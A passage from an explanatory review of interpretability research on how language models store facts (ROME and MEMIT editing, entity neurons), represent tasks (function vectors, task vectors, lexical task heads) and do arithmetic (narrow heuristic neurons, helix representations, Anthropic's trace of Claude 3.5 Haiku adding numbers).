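Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The update Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding it to W gives an edited matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The Space Needle's key now returns (0, 1), which stands for Paris, and the Eiffel Tower's key still does too.

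The factor C⁻¹ keeps the edit from changing the Eiffel Tower's output. The two keys overlap, since both have 1 as their first coordinate, so an update using k\* in place of C⁻¹k\* would have changed that output to (−1, 2). The actual edit uses the vector (1, −1), whose dot product with the Eiffel Tower's key, (1, 1), is zero, so the output stays the same. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so an edit cannot leave every other key's output exactly unchanged.

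### Results of editing, and many facts at once

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from a question-answering benchmark. GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 22.2% of the questions before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this result does not set ROME apart. Testing paraphrases and other facts is a better check of the memory view, because a method could succeed on the edited sentence by teaching the model a response to that sentence alone, or by making it more likely to give the new answer whatever the subject.

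To test for both failures, they built a dataset of counterfactual statements that the model would not have seen in training. They report that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and stayed specific to the edited subject, whereas the other methods they tried achieved one at the expense of the other. This was strong support for the view at the time, though it came from short answers by models that are small by today's standards.

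ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers and handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods. When edits to two relations were mixed, performance was close to the average for the two edited separately.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how the mathematics changed. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only asks for a close fit. If K_E and V_E contain all the new keys and values, it minimises

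λ‖ŴK − WK‖² + ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖²

where λ sets the importance of preserving old outputs. The solution for any number of edits is

Ŵ = W + (V_E − WK_E) K_Eᵀ (λC + K_E K_Eᵀ)⁻¹

In the Space Needle example, setting λ to 0.25 gives the output (0.2, 0.8), which is mostly Paris with some Seattle left over. The Eiffel Tower's output is again unchanged.

### Enrichment at the subject and recall near the answer

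Causal tracing and ablation both change activations, which makes it hard to tell a component that supplies a fact from one that passes it along. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead. They trained four models, including GPT-2 XL and a version of Llama 3, on invented facts, such as which actors appeared together in a nonexistent film. They then ran each model with its weights from before this training, but switched to the new weights at chosen token positions. If the model gave the new fact, the new weights at those positions were enough to supply it.

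The models recovered almost all of the performance of the fully retrained versions when they used the new weights at only two positions, the name of the first actor and the last token before the answer. When they used the new weights at every other position instead, they recovered almost none. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five next tokens.

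The model could sometimes recall the fact with new weights at the actor's name alone, as the 2023 account of enrichment would suggest, and sometimes with new weights at the last token alone. In the second case, the position of the actor's name held no new information, and the model recalled the fact just before answering. Recall still happened at the last token in a question whose last token was not part of the phrase expressing the relation.

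To see which parts of the model did this late recall, Nief and colleagues combined weights from two other versions of the model. One had learned the kind of task but not the tested relation, and the other had learned the relation. Attention needed only the general training, but the feed-forward layers near the end of the model needed training on the relation. This supports the idea that feed-forward layers hold the content of a fact, but it puts some of that content near the answer, whereas ROME writes at the subject. Facts learned in brief extra training might also be stored differently from those learned in the original training.

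### Neurons for single entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports some of the clearest examples of addresses. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Some neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B similarly respond to a single entity. Suppressing one of these neurons made the model lose facts about its entity. Artificially activating one was usually enough to retrieve the facts, at least for questions that the model could already answer. These effects persisted when the text referred to the entity in different ways, so different names can lead to the same address.

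The neurons may identify the entity without holding the facts about it, and the paper calls them "access points for factual retrieval". That could make their presence in Qwen models compatible with the finding that these models keep more of their factual associations in attention. Similar neurons appeared in Qwen3-8B, but the evidence was weaker and less consistent in other model families. Single-entity neurons are therefore one way to organise such a memory rather than something every model has.

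### How many jobs a neuron has

For years, each neuron seemed to mix many unrelated patterns, which would make its key and value a poor guide to what the model had stored. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

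Recent work is more favourable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feed-forward neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features sparse autoencoders learn. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

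In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and a negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's usual output. Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job.

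In one of the essay's examples, a neuron that at first detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Its key had come to match two wordings of the same expression.

Unrelated facts can depend on the same neuron, even when that neuron has one consistent function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

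Other measurements suggest that each prediction draws on many entries. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token when the same rise in error is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold.

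These results fit a memory whose entries are readable and shared by many facts better than one where each fact has its own neuron. Such sharing would explain why overwriting a fact by changing a few neurons could disturb other facts.

### What should happen when the wording changes

On this view, the wording of a question matters only through the vectors it produces. A new wording works if its vector matches the old key. ROME's formula makes this precise for an edited layer. An input with key k receives the following share of the edit:

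share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

In the two-dimensional example, this is the first coordinate of k minus the second. If another way of naming the Space Needle produced the key (0.9, 0.1), it would receive 80% of the edit, and the layer's output would change from (0.8, 0.1) to (0, 0.9). A wording that produced (0.2, 0.1) would miss the address and retrieve little of either the original fact or its replacement, because the unedited matrix returns only (0.1, 0.1) for that key and the key receives only 10% of the edit.

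These models process text from left to right, so words after the subject cannot affect the activations at the subject's last token. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle stands in" therefore produce the same key there. Paraphrases of this kind test whether later layers can extract the new fact, but not whether a different way of naming the subject produces a similar key. Using a nickname, a description or another language for the subject is a harder test, because the early layers have to convert different tokens into a similar vector.

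Reversing a fact changes its address altogether. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" has Tim Cook as its subject, while "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" starts from Apple. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that MEMIT must process the two separately. A change of question format could also make late recall miss an entry, even if the model has recognised the subject, because the vector at the last token depends on the whole prompt.

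Similarly, a model could fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two" because the words produce vectors unlike those for "44 + 22". But any failure can be attributed to a poor match after the fact. To test the explanation, researchers have to measure the match separately from the answer, or edit the memory through one wording and try another. If a model answers "Seattle" to two wordings of a question, and an edit made through the first does not affect its answer to the second, the second answer must depend on something the edit did not change.

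## The view that a task signal calls a shared circuit

On the shared-circuit view, a compact representation of a task, such as giving a country's capital, works like the name of a function in a program. Writing capital("France") runs instructions stored elsewhere in the program, and any other line can call the same function without repeating them. Similarly, every form of the problem should produce the same task representation and so reach the same components of the model.

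### Function vectors

The first evidence came from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it should continue with "small", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token:

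1. They collected prompts that demonstrate a task t and that the model completes correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. For head j, call this average āⱼ.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt while replacing one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer y rose:

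effect of head j = P(y | shuffled prompt, head j set to āⱼ) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest scores, which in GPT-J meant 10 out of 448. The function vector for task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σⱼ āⱼ

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. The paper scored only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so the results measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Across six tasks, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

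The vector also worked in ordinary sentences and could override their wording. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" and added the antonym vector, the model produced an antonym 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4% without it.

Two results suggest that the vector triggers a computation instead of supplying the answer. First, the vector had little effect when added in late layers, where few computations remain. Second, a fixed shift in the space of word vectors could not produce antonyms. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would have to be zero.

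### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson used the whole residual stream instead of selected heads in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. They then ran "Corn →" without examples and replaced the vector at its arrow with the saved one. They used plum as a dummy question so that the saved vector would not depend on corn.

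Across 18 tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, models given the vector instead of examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

In another test, the prompt kept its examples, but the inserted vector came from a different task. When the examples showed choosing the last item in a list and the vector came from the task of choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time. It therefore relied mainly on the vector rather than the examples.

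How models construct these vectors is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may be closer to a blend of examples than to an abstract name for the task, and there would be no obvious reason for a written instruction to produce the same one.

### Instructions and examples

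Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared examples with instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They adapted the method for function vectors to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that gave no information about the task, including Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks.

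Instructions also produced working function vectors, which in the best models raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each kind of prompt, only 4 were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is well above chance, which would average about 0.4 heads in the larger model, but most of the top heads still depend on how the prompt presents the task.

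Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, using heads identified with one kind of prompt and activations recorded with the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. Heads identified with instructions usually worked fairly well with activations from examples, but the reverse combination lost more accuracy. The researchers infer that the heads a model uses for instructions also play a minor part when it reads examples, and that the heads it uses for examples contribute less when it reads instructions.

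Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

These results are evidence against a single task representation that every prompt produces, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) makes that possibility more plausible. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by question format rather than by concept, and those within a format pointed in nearly the same direction (their average cosine similarity was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction). Vectors built from other heads, chosen for how consistently their activations tracked the concept, clustered by concept across formats. The heads with the largest measured effect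 on the answer may therefore not be the ones whose activations change least with the format.

### A signal that forms just before the answer

The position in the prompt also matters. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They took vectors from several of these formatting tokens and inserted each into the matching position of a prompt without examples.

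Vectors from the colon just before the answer restored performance on most tasks. Vectors from the other formatting tokens mostly had no effect, even though a linear probe could use any of them to identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. The model thus carries information about the task through much of the prompt, but doesn't form a representation that can start the task until it is about to answer.

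A probe might therefore find "antonym" in the activations for two wordings, even if only one of them produces a signal that works.

### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence for a signal that instructions and examples share. The study used 17 simple tasks, including finding capitals, currencies and antonyms, translating words and forming plurals. It covered 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the wording of the prompt could change Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms by a factor of four.

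The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head. In many prompts, some heads' outputs decoded to words describing the task rather than the answer. For "The antonym of push is", one head's top words included "opposite" and "reverse". Another head's output decoded to "cities" when the task was to name a capital and to "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualified on a prompt if at least one of its ten top-ranked tokens was in a list of words describing the task. It qualified for a prompt style (instructions or examples) if it met that test on at least 10% of the prompts. These thresholds are lenient and the word lists involve judgement, although the heads were similar when several other language models generated the lists.

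For the average task, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. A head could copy the word "city" from an instruction that contains it. But "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains no such word, so a head that outputs "cities" there must reflect something the model inferred from the examples.

To test whether the heads do the same job in both styles, the researchers averaged the heads' activations over many prompts and inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averaging removes most of what is specific to one country, so the inserted averages should supply the task but not the answer. The researchers also scaled the averages to vary the strength of the signal.

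Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. For tasks near 10%, the heads account for little of what the task requires. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads.

### Failed prompts and their repair

Yang and colleagues then found that prompts the model answered correctly activated more of the lexical task heads than prompts it got wrong, and activated them more strongly on average. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

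That is only a correlation, since an easier prompt might both strengthen the signal and help in some other way. The repair experiment tested cause and effect. The researchers took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the activations of the lexical task heads with scaled averages from successful prompts. This corrected only some of the answers.

The same intervention affected a second group, the retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself. As the researchers strengthened the task signal, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each raised that answer's score by more.

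A small change in the task signal could reverse an answer. Suppose a model is asked which company made the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*. In this invented example, "Dodge" scores 4 times the strength of the task signal, while the film's title scores a constant 2.4 because it is associated with the car. At a signal strength of 0.5, "Dodge" scores 2.0, so the model answers with the film's title. At 0.7, "Dodge" scores 2.8 and becomes the answer, even though the model's knowledge of cars hasn't changed.

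A prompt can also activate a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country. Prompts containing this example tended to produce a weaker signal for producers and a stronger one for countries than unambiguous prompts did.

A second test used lists of numbers. The examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4" demonstrate choosing the even number, and the model then did so for new lists 94% of the time. Changing the second example to "[4, 3] → 4" made the examples fit "choose the first number" equally well, and accuracy at choosing the even number fell to 0%. The model followed the other task although it could still find even numbers, so this result is better evidence of competition between tasks than of a failure to perform one.

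The repair is evidence that the model could already do the task, because the inserted averages came from prompts about many different inputs. It is weaker evidence about why the original prompt failed, since amplifying the task signal might overcome some other obstacle even if the signal was already strong enough. The answers that stayed wrong may reflect knowledge the model lacks, but establishing that requires other tests.

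### Different heads and shared heads

Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples mostly use different heads, while Yang and colleagues found that they mostly share them. Both results can be true because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads separately for each kind of prompt, by how much each head raised the probability of the right answer. Yang and colleagues selected heads whose outputs decode to words for the task.

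The two methods find mostly different components. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the lexical task heads and the 20 heads that contribute most to function vectors across tasks.

A model plausibly infers the task from examples in one way and reads it from an instruction in another, then uses some of the same heads in both cases to guide retrieval. The two kinds of prompt would then produce a partly shared signal, which is a weaker claim than the original idea of a single vector for each task. This account also allows for a task representation that doesn't decode to words, which the logit lens would miss.

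### The same program in different languages

Programming offers a harder test, because the same computation can look very different in Python and Haskell. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, first looked for where models store what they have understood of a request. They gave 26 models descriptions of programs to write, each followed by a standard closing passage. Once a model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from its activations at the closing passage.

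The best coding models could still write many of the programs. Christensen and colleagues proposed that their state at the closing passage is roughly a sum of separate parts:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(function) + Z_L(language) + Z_S(strategy)

Z₀ is common to all requests, the function is what the program computes, and the strategy is whether it uses a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself). If the equation is right, subtracting the state for "sum the digits" in Haskell from the state for "multiply the digits" in Haskell should leave only the difference between the two functions. Adding that difference to the state for "sum the digits" in Java should then make the model write a Java program that multiplies digits.

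They averaged such differences over several programming languages, leaving out the language of the program they wanted to change. They tested four tasks in ten languages on two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent model without attention. They counted an edit as successful only if the resulting program passed six tests and showed the intended change. Edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the target language. The edits could also supply a function and a language to a prompt that specified neither, but changing function, language and strategy together was much harder. The same edits failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

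A single example could supply the function as well. The researchers showed a model a program in one language, saved its state at the closing passage and inserted it into a prompt that asked for code in another language. The model could then often write the program in that language, even when the algorithm was an arbitrary sequence of steps the researchers had invented.

To check whether the saved state was just a copy of the example, the models were asked to write the program in the original language. With the example visible, Gemma-4-31B reproduced it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With only the inserted state, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases, none of them identical to the example. RWKV-7 still reproduced the example exactly in 35 cases with only the inserted state, so its saved state retains far more of the original wording.

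Even in Gemma, the transferred state was not free of its source. In one case, the researchers used a difference taken from Haskell to make a Java program iterate. When asked directly for iteration, the model wrote the Java program in one way. After the Haskell edit, it wrote valid Java that processed the data as a stream and combined the results, an approach closer to Haskell's style. The researchers therefore add a correction to the strategy part that depends on the source language:

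Z_S ≈ Z_S(strategy) + δ(strategy, language)

Averaging over several languages cancels whatever differs between them, including much of this correction, so the "shared" representation is partly a product of the averaging.

Good predictions do not guarantee a reusable state in a given place. Two versions of a small model, trained on artificial data that combined three functions with eight invented languages, predicted the text equally well. Edits that combined a function with a language succeeded 99% of the time in the version that could look back only eight tokens, but only 9% of the time in the version that could look back at the whole text, perhaps because that version did not have to carry the information forward to the closing passage.

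The main experiments also varied the programming language more than the wording of the request, since the prompts that supplied an edit and those that received it used the same words to describe each task. The experiments show that one internal state can lead to many forms of output, but they do not show whether many wordings of a problem lead to one internal state. The "forty-four plus twenty-two" example depends on the latter.

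### A weak or mixed signal

The view predicts that when a wording fails, the signal it sends to an intact procedure is too weak or too mixed. For example, the words "forty-four plus twenty-two" would not activate addition strongly enough, or would also activate something else, such as continuing a sentence about numbers.

Strengthening the signal for addition should then correct the answer without further training. A signal taken from sums in digits should help with sums in words, just as signals from examples and instructions had similar effects on capitals. The same components should also carry out the sum in both forms, which researchers can check by comparing the neurons involved.

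If the prompt triggers the wrong task, the model should often give a sensible answer to a different question, like "America" for the Bluesmobile. It might answer "forty-four plus twenty-two" with 22, which is the right answer to a subtraction. An answer such as 67 would look more like a mistake in addition. These errors aren't decisive evidence, however, because two competing signals might also disturb a calculation.

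### Lookups and longer procedures

Most of the tasks in these experiments require a single lookup, such as finding a country's capital, translating a word, or giving the past tense of a verb. The model may already have "Paris" available when it processes "France", in which case the task signal only has to select it. Selecting an available answer is much easier than starting and controlling a calculation with several steps, so these results are little evidence that a task signal can do the latter.

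Single vectors work less well on harder tasks. For two counting tasks, Li and colleagues found that vectors from 32-example prompts recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with those examples. When a prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, the vector mostly restored only the first. The model formed signals for the later tasks at the commas before their answers, but inserting those signals was not enough to restore the full sequence.

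Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found a similar contrast within one sentence. With ten examples, models can learn to pick out either the negating word in a sentence like "I do not call customer service often" or the part of the sentence that it negates. Function and task vectors recovered about 80–90% of performance on finding the word, but only 0–50% on finding the part it negates. The test included only sentences the models had handled correctly with examples, so inability to do the task cannot explain the gap.

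Accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. Given ten examples, Qwen3-4B identified the negated part correctly in 76.0% of sentences when it had to copy that part out, in 32.6% when it had to give only the last word of it, and in none when it had to label each token 0 or 1. A weak task signal could explain this, but so could the extra work of producing the labels.

A model may have a task signal for a longer procedure even when a vector fails to transfer it. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal may be spread over several tokens or layers, so a patch at one position would miss most of it. Christensen and colleagues changed many layers and positions at once and obtained whole working programs. Yang and colleagues activated the heads for both steps of two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, and recovered 12–50% of performance. These results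 may not extend to carrying out longer procedures, because a model can write a program that adds digits without adding them itself, and it can answer the question about the park with two lookups.

For arithmetic, the view also depends on there being one procedure to call. Patching a clear signal for addition would produce the right answer whether the signal reached a single general method or a collection of narrow rules.

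## The view that arithmetic is a collection of narrow rules

Children learn column addition as one method that works for any two numbers: add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move one column to the left. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a comparable method in four language models. They concluded that the models combine many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following one method or simply memorising sums. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps to find an answer but does not determine it alone. Each rule is an entry in a feed-forward memory. The entry's key matches a numerical pattern, and its value raises the scores of suitable answers.

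### From layers to single neurons

Most of the evidence comes from Llama-3-8B. It solved 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications using numbers from 0 to 300. The researchers located the circuit using only problems that the model got right.

They first patched whole components. With all the feed-forward layers in place, addition needed only six attention heads and multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads that copy information to the "=" sign served all four operations, one for each number and one for the operator. The first feed-forward layer had already added information about each number. One of its neurons responded to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.

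The researchers then patched single neurons in the second half of the model, where the answer first becomes readable. In each layer, the 200 most important neurons, about 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough for high faithfulness when the rest were set to their average activations. Each operation therefore had a set of 3,200 important neurons. The sets for two operations had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54, so roughly 30% of the neurons in one set were not in the other.

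### Matching neurons to rules

For each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had recognisable patterns, which they used to define several types of rule:

- A range rule applies when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- A remainder rule applies when a value leaves a certain remainder, as when it is even.
- A digit rule applies when a value has certain digits in certain places, such as 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units.
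- An identical-numbers rule applies when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, neurons of this type raise the score of "0".
- A multi-result rule, used only for division, raises a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

To test whether a neuron follows the rule "the result ends in 6", the researchers multiplied its activation on each problem by how much its output raises the logit of the right answer, measured with the logit lens. They then took the k problems with the highest products, where k is the total number of problems that fit the rule. They counted the neuron as a match if at least 60% of those k problems fit the rule. For rules about only one of the two numbers in a problem, they used the activation alone, because such neurons often pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer directly.

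This procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. That figure depends on the researchers' choices to define the rules after looking at the patterns, set the 60% threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and let one neuron match several rules. The procedure also matches a neuron that responds from 105 to 205 to a rule for 100 to 200. So the result is good evidence that most of these neurons respond in regular ways, but weaker evidence that each label is exact.

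### A sum by voting

In an invented example, four neurons respond to 44 + 22, and each adds one point to every number that fits its rule:

| Rule | 66 | 76 | 63 | 56 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is from 50 to 79 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is from 60 to 89 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result ends in 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is a multiple of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

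Only 66 fits all four rules, so the model answers 66, although no neuron stores the fact that 44 + 22 = 66. Each rule also helps with many other sums.

Without the first rule, 66 would still win by 3 points to 2. Without the last one, it would tie with 76. If both range rules were removed, it would tie with 6, 36 and 96. A model that works this way can lose one rule and still answer correctly, but fail when it loses several.

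### What ablation and training show

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they switched off every neuron that matched a given rule and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fitted the rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy usually fell further on the problems that fitted. The average drop was 29%, from a starting accuracy of about 95%. They suggest the drop was not larger because several rules support each answer and some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

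In the second test, they used each problem's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. This is stronger evidence because the labels predicted which neurons mattered for individual problems.

The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Across 50 problems the model solved and 50 it failed, the failed ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to be the cause. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems.

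To test whether the rules replaced an earlier method, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each stage, neurons from that final set accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version.

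There was therefore no sign that the rules had displaced a different method, at least after step 23,000. But Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic. The fully trained model solved 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions on numbers up to 300, so a model that adds reliably may have developed differently.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a more unified method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that these models represent a number a with nine values:

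B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value places the number on a line. Each pair of cosine and sine values places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. The circle with T = 10 therefore shows the last digit, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

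Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial of 10, each step is 36°, so 44 is at 144° and 22 is at 72°. Together they make 216°, the position of 6. On the dial of 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 158.4° and 79.2° add up to 237.6°, the position of 66. A network could calculate the new position with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. For results below 100, the dial of 100 would be enough if the model represented every angle exactly. But 66 and 67 are only 3.6° apart on that dial, so a small error could confuse them. On the dial of 10 they are 36° apart.

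To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the residual stream at the first number. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

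Replacing the real activation at the last token with a helix for the sum also worked well. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix from the helices for the two numbers, and layers 19 to 27 seem to convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation between the two, though they suspect that layers 14 to 18 perform it using trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that rotation could be one of several methods working together. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The evidence that models represent numbers on a helix when adding is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotating it.

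### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activations down into interpretable features and mapped which features fed into which. The model worked along two paths at once:

1. On the rough path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the precise path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

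Only 95 is close to 92 and ends in 5. The precise path works like a lookup table for single digits, much as people remember that 6 + 9 = 15. But the model did not carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as column addition requires.

When asked how it got the answer, the model nevertheless described column addition: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it produced an answer in a single pass.

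The lookup feature for 6 + 9 covers a narrow set of digits, but the model uses it in very different kinds of text, not only in explicit sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### Whether the accounts are compatible

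Some of the narrow rules may be what a helix looks like one neuron at a time. Suppose that a neuron reads the dial of 10 and receives the input

cos(2π(a + b − 6)/10)

The input cos(2π(a + b − 6)/10) equals 1 when the sum a + b ends in 6 and about 0.81 when it ends in 5 or 7. A neuron that activates only when this input is above 0.9 follows the rule "the result ends in 6". The input cos(2π(a + b − 66)/100) is above 0.6 for sums from 52 to 80, so a neuron with that threshold follows a range rule. It also activates for sums from 152 to 180, because the cosine repeats every 100.

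Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves of this kind in GPT-J. The inputs to its most important neurons rose and fell with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance those neurons supported.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already described a split similar to the one in Claude. Slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves give properties such as whether it is even. The paper attributes the fast-wave part mainly to attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feed-forward layers do most of the computation in GPT-J.

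The match is incomplete, because some of the remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues tested involve division by 3, 7, 11 or 13, and none of the four dials tracks those remainders directly. The "multiple of 3" rule in the example above would need another mechanism.

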